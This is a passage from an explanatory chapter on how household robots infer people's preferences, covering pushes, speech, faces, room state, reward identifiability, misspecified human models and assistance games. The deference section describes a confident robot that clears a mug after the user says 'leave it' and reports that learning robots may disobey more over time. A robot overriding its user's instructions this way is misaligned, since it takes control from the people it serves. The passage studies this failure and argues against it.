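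In the common account, a user who says "slower" has chosen that word from everything they might have said, and it stands for all the slower versions of what the robot just did. Considering the alternatives also helps the robot avoid taking instructions too literally. A robot that freezes in the middle of the kitchen is complying with "don't touch the post", but a user who wanted it to freeze would have said "stop".

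In *Pack It My Way*, Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) compared two ways of relaying a user's spoken wishes to a robot arm that packs a container. In one, the user stopped the robot with an open palm and talked to a human expert, who took over the controls. In the other, software turned a single sentence, such as "3 cm from the fragile object", into a position. The robot stored the relation between the objects and reused it after the researchers rearranged them.

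The software did about as well as the expert for two of the three kinds of preference, even though people gave it shorter and less detailed instructions. The 12 participants found both equally easy to use, but more of them thought the expert was reliable. The software's performance is encouraging for a household that can't keep an expert on call. But the software matched keywords, and words like "tightly" stood for distances the researchers had fixed beforehand. A user who meant a different distance would have had to give a number.

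Speech seems the natural choice for users who can't push a robot's arm or press a button, but the evidence here is indirect. The participants came from a university and could all raise a hand to stop the robot. Some conditions that cause paralysis also affect speech, so a speech recogniser that works for students may fail for the people who need it most.

### A push with a few words

A user who shoves the arm away and says "mind the drawing!" gives the robot the amount and the reason together. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, built a method for such cases. A language model receives the words together with a summary of what the push changed, and works out which features the user was talking about, how far their weights should move and how confident it is. For each feature, the method then calculates

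new weight = old weight + [σ² / (Λσ² + 1)] × (change from the push) + [1 / (Λσ² + 1)] × (change suggested by the words).

Here σ² is the uncertainty about the words, and Λ is how strongly the robot keeps its old weight. Λ is small for features the user mentioned and large for the others. If Λ = 1 for distance from the drawing and the words are clear (σ² = 0.1), the robot applies 91% of the change from the words and 9% of the change from the push. If the user only shouts "careful!" (σ² = 10), those figures become 9% and 91%. The push might also have brought the arm nearer to the mug, which the user didn't mention. With Λ = 100 and σ² = 10, the robot applies only 1% of that accidental change.

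In a simulated arm task, the error in the learned weights was 0.10 with pushes alone, 0.043 with a language model's suggestion alone, and 0.044 with both. The push therefore seemed to add nothing once the language model had been told about it. Combining the two did help when 15 non-experts taught a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice. The combination produced significantly lower errors than either the physical corrections or the language model's suggestion alone, and participants ranked it first. Simulated users had named the features directly, but the real participants said things like "move to the right lane", which matched no feature, and the method then relied on the steering.

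Participants also found the combination easier to understand than physical corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use. Abi Nader and colleagues chose a car because arms with many joints are hard for novices to control, so it is unclear how well this would work at a kitchen table. Recording, transcribing and interpreting a remark also took roughly three to six seconds in their studies, and an arm moving at 20 centimetres a second covers more than half a metre in that time.

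### Faces, glances and hesitation

Users react to robots even when they aren't trying to teach them. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested whether a machine can learn from such reactions. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care, but nobody asked them to teach or react.

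Before training a network, the six researchers tried to rank the three objects from best to worst themselves, by watching the faces alongside a version of the game that hid what each object was. On average they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Only one of the six did significantly better than chance, with about 78%, so faces do contain the information, but people mostly miss it even when they are looking for it.

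A neural network trained on head movements and facial muscles also beat chance. With ten new observers, the taxi updated its estimate of the rewards as it drove, and for seven of them its most probable final estimate led to the best behaviour. The researchers then applied the network to films of people watching a real robot sort cans from other rubbish. Its ranking of eight attempts had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is the most impressive result, since the network had learned from a different task, but it came from averaging the reactions of many observers, and a household has only a few people.

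A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and like praise, it may come before the event. Above all, these people sat in a quiet room watching the machine, but Cui and colleagues point out that people in everyday settings are usually busy with their own tasks.

A robot working alongside a person has more context to draw on. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) proposes inferring what the person assumes about the goal, the surroundings and the household's norms from their request, tone of voice, hesitation, shifts of gaze and corrective movements. The robot then checks these assumptions for mismatches with its own picture of the situation. For example, a user who says "clear the table" and then glances at the mug may be assuming that the robot knows about the tea in it. If the robot can't settle the matter with its own sensors, the design lets it consult networked ones.

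A user's actions are better evidence of what they want than their glances. If a user slides the mug to the far end of the table just before the robot arrives, the robot can treat the move as a choice like any other, because the user could have left the mug where it was.

### What the house already shows

A robot can find evidence of what people want in the state of a room, even when nobody is there. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, the people who live there have probably been walking around it.

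Their algorithm starts with a possible reward function, simulates what a person with that reward function might have done in the past, and calculates how probable the present state would then be. It adjusts the reward function to maximize that probability. As a simple example, suppose a family that doesn't care about the child's drawing has a 10% chance of spoiling it on any day, and a family that does care has a 1% chance. If the robot initially assigns a 50% probability to the family caring and finds the drawing intact after 10 days, that probability rises to 72%. After 30 days it is 95%.

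Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds. When told only to go to a door, the robot walked around a vase on the way. It also inferred from a basket of apples that it should pick more, and from a running toy train and a missing battery that it should replace the train's battery when it next ran out. Penalising every change would have protected the vase, but robots built that way left the apples on the trees and let the train stop if nobody had asked them to keep it running.

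The algorithm failed when the vase stood somewhere the person would never have walked. The intact vase was then no evidence that the person had avoided it on purpose, so the robot broke it. When the robot was unsure where the person had started, it considered more possible routes and so avoided the vase. Many household objects are similarly out of the way, such as an heirloom on a high shelf that nobody has touched for years.

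A messy kitchen table causes a different problem. If a dirty plate has been there since breakfast, the robot would infer by the same reasoning that the family wants it there. The robot has to add this inferred reward to the one from its instructions, and Shah and colleagues had to tune the balance between them. If the inferred reward counts for too much, the robot clears nothing. They also gave the robot hand-made features and full knowledge of how its world worked, which they call unrealistic assumptions.

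### How the signals compare

The ratings below are rough judgements based on these experiments.

| Signal | Information per use | Effort | Main ambiguity | Risk of reading what nobody meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | High: direction and amount | Reach and strength | Which feature mattered | Medium, from bumps and side effects |
| Improved plan | High: one path better than another | Minutes per task | Why it is better | Low |
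| "Slower" | Medium: one feature and a direction | A word | How much | Low, if the user was talking to the robot |
| Push with words | Highest | Both at once | Indirect phrasing | Low |
| Face, gaze, tone | Low | None | The cause of the reaction | High |
| State of the house | Low for each object, but covers many | None | Care, habit or neglect | High |

The signals that take no effort from the user are also the ones a robot is most likely to misread. Suppose a user grimaces 40 times a day in front of the robot, and two of the grimaces are about something it did. Even if the robot can tell whether a grimace concerns it 90% of the time, it will correctly pick out 1.8 a day on average and wrongly pick out 3.8. About two thirds of the grimaces it learns from will have nothing to do with it. More data won't fix this if the errors have a pattern. For example, a user who is always grumpy at breakfast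 would slowly teach the robot that clearing the table is wrong.

The robot also has to watch people constantly to collect these signals. It needs a camera to find the plate, but it doesn't need to film faces for that. Cui and colleagues obtained their participants' consent but warn that others could use the technique without consent to infer people's beliefs on sensitive topics or make messages more persuasive. They also expect it to work less well for groups that were rare in the training data. The owner of a home may have agreed to be recorded, but guests and children probably haven't. Processing the data inside the house, as Kotapati and colleagues did with speech, keeps recordings away from the manufacturer but not from other family members.

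Cui and colleagues also warn that people may fake their facial expressions if they know a robot responds to them. For example, a child could learn that looking miserable keeps the robot away from the toys.

It is safer for the robot to respond to unintended signals by asking a question than by changing its reward model directly. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that when an instruction conflicts with the state of the house, the robot could point out the conflict and ask. If the user frowns as the gripper nears the mug, the robot could ask "Shall I leave this?", which takes a second to answer. At the rates above, it would ask five or six such questions a day, most of them unnecessary.

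## What the robot must assume about the person

A robot that asks "Shall I leave this?" can learn what the user wants from a "yes" only if it assumes that this user says yes when they mean it. All the methods for learning from feedback depend on assumptions of this kind:

- The user has wishes that a reward function can express.
- The user's feedback depends on those wishes in a way the robot knows. The robot might assume that the user is noisily rational, for example, or that they stay silent when they are satisfied. These are assumptions about the user's *habits*.
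- The robot knows which alternatives the user had in mind when they said "good", pushed the arm or picked a clip.

### Two users who say the same things

Ada wants the robot to leave her half-full mug on the table, and she says what she thinks. Ben wants the robot to clear his mug away, but he grew up in a family that thought it rude to let anyone go to trouble for you. If the robot leaves his mug, he says "good" to avoid seeming demanding. If it takes the mug, he says "no, please don't bother", which the robot records as "bad".

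| User | Wish | Habit | Robot leaves the mug | Robot takes the mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Mug stays | Says what she thinks | "Good" | "Bad" |
| Ben | Mug goes | Declines favours | "Good" | "Bad" |

A robot that considers only frank users will be certain that Ben wants his mug left alone. A robot that also allows for politeness still can't learn from feedback which kind of user it has. Suppose it starts with a 95% probability that its user is like Ada and a 5% probability that its user is like Ben. Both kinds of user would always give the same feedback, so after a thousand mornings the probabilities are still 95% and 5%.

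*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this problem with physics. If two theories will always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one a physicist uses. The robot could likewise use either explanation if it only had to predict Ben's words. But it also has to decide what to do with the mug, and the two explanations lead to opposite actions.

A human guest who notices that Ben pours the tea away as soon as he is alone might conclude that he doesn't want it. This conclusion assumes that people follow their own wishes when they act for themselves. Someone who wanted to keep the tea but always acted against their wishes would do exactly the same thing. Nobody thinks such people exist, but that belief doesn't come from watching Ben.

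### Why simplicity may not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a general argument. They call the link between what a person wants and what they do a *planner*. The planner p, which includes all the person's habits, biases and mistakes, takes a reward function R and produces a policy π = p(R). The robot can observe π, but not p or R.

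Even if the robot knows the person's policy π perfectly, and so can predict their every reaction, every possible reward function is consistent with π. This is because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π regardless. Watching the person in more situations therefore doesn't solve the problem.

Without assumptions about the user's habits, the robot risks a large loss. Drawing on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the robot does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the largest possible loss. Suppose the right decision about the mug is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so the largest possible loss is 2. A robot that tosses a coin averages 0, a loss of 1 with both Ada and Ben, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

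Scientists often deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Some of the shortest programs describe absurd people:

- Ada wants nothing, and her words are a reflex.
- All Ada wants is to say exactly these words at exactly these moments.
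- Ada hates saying exactly these words at exactly these moments, and she always does what she hates most.

Each of these programs is only a few lines longer than a description of Ada's behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter, because each has to reproduce that behaviour. Every explanation has an opposite that is about as simple, in which Ada has the reverse wishes and acts against them. Armstrong and Mindermann found that measuring a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

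They also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full explanation would have to include this. They don't prove the conjecture, but point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently and that nobody has found a simple method for separating wishes from biases.

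Critics reply that a long explanation can still be the shortest one available. If the brain contains something like wishes and habits, describing them may be the most compact way to reproduce a person's behaviour. They add that, by a similar argument, physicists could not separate the laws of nature from the initial state of the universe. Defenders answer that physics has a natural way to make that division, whereas human behaviour does not.

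Simplicity might also favour Ada over Ben. In a common version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability. If it took 10 extra bits to describe Ben's politeness, the robot would start by considering him 1,024 times less likely than Ada. It would be choosing Ada confidently but for a bad reason, because polite people aren't that rare and the length of a program has nothing to do with how common polite people are.

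Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning what people want is hopeless. People often judge each other's wishes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and think designers should build them into machines. A good one for a household robot would be that people follow their own wishes when they act for themselves. Designers could also survey how often users say "good" out of politeness, which would help more than collecting another thousand mornings of feedback from Ben.

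### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Even if the robot is right about the user's habits and gets unlimited feedback, several reward functions may still fit that feedback. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ones for several types of feedback. Two ways of changing a reward function are especially hard to detect.

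*Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Let Φ be 1 while the robot is holding a plate and 0 otherwise, and let γ be 0.9. Lifting the plate then earns an extra 0.9, and letting go of it costs 1. If the robot lifts the plate and puts it back, the changes add up to 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so it gains nothing by repeating the two. Potential shaping never changes which policy is best.

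*Redistribution* shifts reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the robot puts a mug on a shelf from which mugs fall one time in ten. The user's true reward is 1 if the mug stays and −10 if it falls, an average of −0.1. A reward function that gives −1 if the mug stays and 8 if it falls has the same average, so the two are equivalent as long as the chance of falling stays at one in ten.

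| Chance that the mug falls | Average true reward | Average under the other reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the original shelf) | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1% (a firmer shelf) | 0.89 | −0.91 |
| 50% (a wobbly shelf) | −4.5 | 3.5 |

With the other reward function, the robot would avoid the firm shelf and seek out the wobbly one.

Here is what unlimited feedback of each type would leave undetermined:

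| Type of feedback | What the robot still can't determine |
|---|---|
| A noisily rational user's choices between clips of any length | Rewards for impossible events |
| A noisily rational user's choices between complete runs | Some potential shaping, and rewards for events that can't come up |
| Error-free choices between clips of any length | The scale of the rewards, sometimes much more than that, and rewards for impossible events |
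| A noisily rational person's own actions | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| A perfectly rational person's own actions | Any change that leaves the same actions best |

If praise measured an action's advantage exactly, it would leave the same ambiguity about what the person wants as the actions of a noisily rational person, because Skalse and colleagues assume that such a person chooses actions by their advantage.

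Choices between short clips work best because the user can directly compare a clip of a mug staying on the shelf with a clip of one falling. If the clips are the same length, these choices can't show whether the user wants the robot to hurry or to go on forever. Skalse and colleagues solve this by allowing clips of different lengths, so the user can say whether an extra second of work is better or worse than nothing.

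A user who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. Under the choice formula, the robot can infer how much better one clip is than another from how often the user picks it. A user who always picks the better clip may reveal only how the clips rank. In that case, the robot can't work out whether a small but certain mess is better than a 10% risk of a broken mug. But Skalse and colleagues warn that mistakes give the robot this extra information only if they follow the formula exactly. The robot would also have to ask each question many times, which few households would tolerate.

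Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the robot only needs the best policy for the house where it learned. The ambiguity left by error-free choices is an exception, because those choices reveal only how the person ranks outcomes, and a ranking isn't enough to find the best policy when the results of actions are uncertain.

The ambiguity matters more if the house changes. Suppose the feedback doesn't determine how an action's reward is distributed across its possible outcomes, and the action's chance of success changes, perhaps because the family has bought a new shelf. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward for that action could then have any average value. A robot that moves from a simulator to a real kitchen has the same problem.

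Prior knowledge about the reward, or the tendencies of the learning algorithm, might make a robot unlikely to settle on a reward function that favours falling mugs. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to include both factors and finds that the analysis remains largely unchanged. Combining different types of feedback helps if they leave different aspects of the reward uncertain. Most types leave similar aspects uncertain in a single house, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting feedback in several environments, which a manufacturer could do more easily than a family.

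### The cost of a wrong model

No robot will ever have a perfect model of its user. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the reward a robot learns from people's actions. They proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

The discouraging result applies when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. For any model and any set of observations, Hong and colleagues can construct an imaginary person who differs from the model by as little as they like, but whose reward function the robot gets badly wrong. They do this by changing the person's behaviour only at the exact actions the robot observed. If the robot saw a user push its arm down by 20 centimetres, the imaginary person would differ from the model on pushes of exactly 20 centimetres,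 but not on pushes of 19.9 or 20.1. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely in practice.

The encouraging result needs people's choices to respond smoothly to what they want. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues then prove that

average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the model and the person,

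where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The divergence (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is 0 if the model gives every action the right probability. Suppose a user scolds the robot 80% of the time in some situation, and the model predicted 88%. The divergence is 0.026, so if c is 0.5 and this error is typical, the average squared error is at most 0.104, which corresponds to an error of about 0.32 in a weight. Halving the divergence would halve the limit on the squared error.

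Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails. But in their experiments with simulated biases and with demonstrations by real people, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

This is reassuring about users who behave nearly as the robot expects, but Ben doesn't. A robot that assumes he is frank and wants his mug gone would expect him to say "good" when it takes the mug, but he says "bad". The divergence is so large that the formula allows almost any error.

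*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming noisy rationality did much more harm than irrational behaviour did when the robot knew the kind of irrationality. Some kinds even made it easier to infer what the person wanted.

One simulated person could see at most four steps ahead, so they went to a nearby reward because a better one was out of sight. A robot that assumed the person was noisily rational concluded that the nearby reward was almost as good. Similarly, a user who praises a robot for piling dishes beside the sink may not have considered that they will need that space to cook dinner.

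Ideally, the robot would learn the user's habits from data. Hong and colleagues report that this has worked when researchers specified the kind of error in advance. For example, robots have learned rewards more accurately by also learning what people wrongly believe about how a machine moves. In a simulation in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, two people had the same goal but chose differently because they expected different things to happen next. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both.

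Learning a person's habits is harder when the robot isn't told what kind of error to expect. Hong and colleagues cite another 2019 paper by Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn general biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. I-SABL, which learns what a trainer's silence means, also needs prior knowledge, because it assumes that the trainer's explicit feedback is usually sincere. It would misinterpret Ben's words and, as a result, his silence.

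### Options the user never considered

Another mistake is to assume that the user considered options they didn't know about. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

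Suppose a user tells the robot to leave a mug of tea on the table, believing that the only alternative is to pour the tea away. The robot could also have put the mug on a warming plate, but the user doesn't know that. The robot is considering two reward functions. Under "Tea matters", leaving the mug scores 1, pouring the tea away scores −1 and keeping it warm scores 3. Under "Tea doesn't matter", all three score 0. With β = 1 and an initial probability of 50%, the robot's probability for "Tea matters" changes as follows:

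| Options the robot thinks the user considered | After one request | After three requests |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it or pour it away | 64% | 85% |
| Leave it, pour it away or keep it warm | 26% | 4% |

The robot with the longer list assumes that anyone who cared about the tea would have asked for the warming plate. It therefore wrongly concludes that the person doesn't care about the tea, and each further request makes it more certain of this.

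Freedman and colleagues tested five types of mismatch in four small simulated worlds, with 24 trials of each. The median loss was 0 for every type, because the robot's mistaken beliefs usually didn't change what it did. They also prove that if the person would make the same choice in either case, and the robot is as likely to leave out an option as to add one, the gains and losses cancel out on average.

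However, the average losses differed between types. The average loss was highest when the robot wrongly believed the person could have chosen the best option and also overlooked some options the person did have. In the extreme case, the person's choice was the worst option on the robot's list, and the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural mistake. A simulated person assumed that a demonstration had to end at a square called the "goal", although the best route avoided some lava by never going there. The robot assumed the person had considered that route and rejected it. As a result, it drew the wrong conclusion and lost 0.666 points in a world where reaching the goal was worth 2.

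A home robot can often prevent such mistakes by listing the options: "I can leave it, pour it away or keep it warm." Comparisons between two clips help in the same way, because the user sees both options. If the user does something that isn't on the robot's list of possible actions, the robot can detect that the list is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on safe behaviour.

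### Asking and deferring

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way for a robot to take its own uncertainty into account. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and it is also known as an *assistance game*. The user and the robot both act, and both receive the same reward,

r(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state, a_H is the user's action, a_R is the robot's action and θ stands for what the user wants. The user knows θ, but the robot has only probabilities for it and never observes the reward. It therefore has a reason to watch the user and ask questions, and the user has a reason to act in ways that teach it. Hadfield-Menell explains in an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), that taking this teaching into account can make the robot learn much faster.

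He also says that the robot is guaranteed to let the user switch it off if it thinks it may be wrong about what the user wants and believes the user is perfectly rational. The same reasoning applies to asking whether to clear the mug. Suppose clearing the mug is worth 1 if the user wants it gone and −2 if they don't, and leaving it is worth 0. The table compares clearing the mug at once with asking first and doing what the user says. The 14% error rate is inferred from people's inconsistent verdicts on identical clips.

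| Probability that the user wants the mug gone | Clear it at once | Ask a user who is always right | Ask a user who is wrong 14% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Asking is better in both cases if the user is always right, but if the user makes mistakes, a robot that is 95% sure the user wants the mug gone does better by clearing it without asking. Even if the user said "leave it", the robot would still estimate a 76% chance that they wanted it gone, so it would clear the mug anyway.

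This is one way that deference fails, and Hadfield-Menell expects it to become more likely over time, because a robot that keeps learning becomes more confident. He also reports that a robot that assumes people care about only a few things becomes too sure of its estimates and disobeys more often than it should. For example, if its reward model has no feature for unfinished drinks, it may be almost certain about the mug and still be wrong. Deference doesn't help Ben, because if the robot asks him, he will politely tell it to leave the mug.

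Designers also have to decide how rational the robot should assume its user is. A robot that assumes a more rational user learns more from each reaction, but if it overestimates how rational the user is, it can behave very badly. Hadfield-Menell suggests erring slightly towards underestimating people's rationality.

Too much deference can also cause problems. Clippy, the paperclip assistant that Microsoft added to Word in the 1990s, always went away when told to but annoyed people by constantly offering help. Still, an annoying robot is much better than one that overrules its user. A household robot should probably obey "stop" and "leave it" as fixed rules, even when its own calculation favours carrying on. Hadfield-Menell similarly argues that designers can't list everything people care about, so a robot should listen to people more than its own estimates would suggest.

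Earlier versions of the game with a teaching user assumed that the user knows exactly what the robot believes. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the weaker assumption that the user estimates the robot's beliefs from what it has done so far. Li, Shi and colleagues report that their method outperformed three others in two cooperative tasks. But the method fails if the user's β is too low, because the user's actions become nearly random and the robot can't learn from them.

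Li and colleagues also require that the user's actions keep providing evidence that favours the true θ over every alternative. A robot that allows for both frank and polite users can't get such evidence from Ada or Ben, however long it plays the game.

### Preferences and values

Some philosophers and computer scientists reject the assumption that a reward function can express what people want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences do not adequately represent human values, partly because they leave out much of what values mean to people. Suppose two users both want the robot to leave the post on the table. One has promised to answer a friend's letter, and the other is afraid to open the bills. A thoughtful helper might remind the first to reply and offer to sit down with the second, even though their preference is the same.

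Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't settle which preferences are acceptable. They propose that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. A household robot might leave private letters unread even if one family member would praise it for reading them.

One reply to this objection is that a reward function for clearing tables doesn't have to capture all of a person's values. It can also include reasons, such as by giving points for keeping promises. Standards for a role also leave many details open, since a rule that a good home help respects people's belongings doesn't settle whether this family wants its mugs on the left or the right. The objection therefore seems weak against using a learned score to decide where plates go, but much stronger against letting that score decide everything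 the robot does.

The objection that some values can't be measured on a single scale is harder to answer. A user may be unable to decide whether to throw away a child's old drawing or a grandmother's letter. The choice formula treats this as a tie, so making one option slightly better should make the user prefer it. But many people would be just as torn if the robot offered to wash the dishes as well when it threw away the drawing.

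When a user says that they can't compare two options, a household robot should keep that answer, because it shows that the robot should leave the decision to the family. Christiano and colleagues' program discarded such answers.

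## Generalising from a few answers to a whole house

A robot that has learned what to do with one mug still has to learn what to do with everything else in the house. Suppose a family owns 50 kinds of object, and each could belong in any of ten places. The robot needs log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of information for each kind, which makes 166 bits in total. If it tries one place after another and the user says "good" or "bad" each time, it needs an average of 5.4 verdicts per kind, or 270 for the house. Few people would put up with giving that many, and the count assumes that the user judges every attempt and never makes a mistake.

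The user could name the right place instead, which supplies all 3.3 bits at once, but that still takes 50 answers, and none of them covers half-full mugs or evenings. The robot needs far fewer answers if it knows which objects go together. If the 50 kinds form eight groups, and everything in a group belongs in the same place, eight answers (27 bits) are enough. Learning the groups themselves from the user's feedback would take more answers than that, so the robot has to start with some idea of which differences between objects people care about.

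### When the robot has no feature for "half full"

Feedback changes how much weight a reward model gives to each of its features, but it doesn't create new features.

Suppose the only relevant feature is whether the robot cleared a mug. The user says "bad" on three mornings when it clears a half-full mug and "good" on three when it clears an empty one. The weight that best fits these reactions is zero, so the robot infers that the user doesn't care what happens to mugs. A thousand more mornings in the same proportions would leave the weight at zero.

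The robot could also learn a false rule. If the half-full mug was always Dad's blue one and the empty mugs were always white, a robot with a feature for colour would find that leaving blue mugs alone fits the answers perfectly. It would then never clear Dad's mug from the table, even when it was empty, and would pour away any tea in a white one.

Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a robot should estimate the rationality parameter β along with the weights. In the first case, the user's reactions look random, so the robot would estimate a β near 0 and barely change its reward model. But a low β wouldn't show whether the user is careless or a feature is missing. The method also wouldn't catch the mistake about blue mugs, because the mistaken rule fits every reaction.

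### Asking about a neglected feature

The robot's list can also include a feature that the user has taught it nothing about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person guiding a robot's arm to show it how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was busy with the cup.

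Their model makes the ambiguity explicit. It gives each feature i its own rationality parameter, so the probability of a demonstrated movement is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ),

where φᵢ is the feature's total over the movement, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If either θᵢ or βᵢ is zero, the feature drops out, and the demonstrations look the same. The robot has to ask, and the method, called ASQ, works out what to ask about:

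1. A language model removes the features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task.
2. The robot measures how much each remaining feature varies between demonstrations. It compares this with simulated people who did or didn't attend to that feature, since people hold steady what they attend to.
3. It names the feature that was probably neglected, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.
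4. It learns about the named feature mainly from the new demonstrations and about the others mainly from the old ones.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, they heard an explanation of this kind, watched the robot carry out its current plan, or got no guidance. On a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best movements, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when people heard the explanation. It got worse by 0.016 when they watched the robot and by 0.018 when they got no guidance.

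These differences were statistically significant, but they are small and don't come from the explanation alone. Only the explanation condition used the weighting in step 4, because the other two gave the robot no information about what people had been attending to. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Explanations didn't reduce the workload. Five people preferred them, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. The researchers also made sure the explanation always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether the robot could find it.

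### Adding a feature in words

ASQ chooses from features the robot already has, so it could never ask about "half full" if that weren't on the list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which changes the list itself. When the user corrects the robot in ordinary language, a language model makes up to three kinds of edit:

- *Add* a feature if none of the existing ones covers the complaint, and write the code that computes it.
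- *Generalise* a feature that is too narrow.
- *Mask* features that don't matter here.

If the user said "I'm still drinking that!", FLEX might add a feature for how full the mug is, generalise it to any unfinished drink, and mask the colour of the mug. The robot still has to learn the weights from demonstrations. FLEX uses language only to find out which features matter, so from "stay even further away from the laptop" it learns that the laptop matters, but not how far away to stay. The new code also needs information about each object's properties. In the experiments this came from written descriptions, but a kitchen robot would need a camera that can see into the mug.

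In seven small simulated navigation problems, robots using FLEX scored 0.91 to 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. An earlier method that only adds features scored 0.59 to 1.00. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once produced scores of 0.64 to 0.99, so splitting the job into three edits made the results much more reliable.

Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then typed corrections over five rounds for each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher on task performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences than the method that only adds features. Compared with the method that starts with a long list of features and only masks them, they rated FLEX significantly higher only on understanding what they meant. They didn't rate it significantly easier to use than either method.

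This is encouraging for untrained users, who could fix the robot's list of features by complaining in their own words. But the researchers told participants what to want, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed them the ideal movement next to the robot's. Participants also watched the robot only in simulation, because some of the competing methods made the arm move erratically. At home, nobody shows users the ideal movement, and they may want less conventional things.

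### A household rule from a handful of examples

Language models can also supply the groups that let a robot learn from eight answers what would otherwise take 50. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) built a robot that picks things up from the floor and puts them where a particular person wants them. The person first types a few examples: yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, dark purple shirts and black shirts in the closet. A language model summarises these as a rule, "light-colored clothes go in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet", and applies it to objects the person didn't mention, such as navy socks.

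The rule also makes it easier for the robot to recognise things. A program extracts the categories from the rule and gives them to an image classifier, which then only has to decide whether a garment is light or dark, not which of thousands of objects it is. The same procedure can learn how to handle things, for example that the robot may toss socks but should place shirts.

Wu and colleagues tested the rules on 96 written scenarios from living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each had two to five places to put things, with two example objects per place and two new ones to sort. The language model put 91.2% of the new objects in the right place. Guessing would have got 20% to 50% right, depending on the number of places. In real rooms, the robot correctly put away 85.0% of objects, which would leave the user with three in every 20 to deal with. That is good for so little teaching.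 The language model was a version of GPT-3, so a current one might well do better.

If there are ten places and the user gives two examples for each, those 20 examples supply about 3.3 bits each, or 66 bits in total. The other 100 bits needed to place all 50 kinds of object have to come from what the language model has learned about how people sort their belongings.

For the kitchen table, the examples might show the plate and the empty mug going in the dishwasher, while the half-full mug, the drawing and an unanswered letter stay. A language model could sum this up as "clear dirty dishes, but leave papers and unfinished drinks", which also covers the glass of juice on the arm of the sofa. It could just as easily produce "leave papers and drinks", and a robot following that rule would leave the cold tea as well.

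### Asking at the right moment

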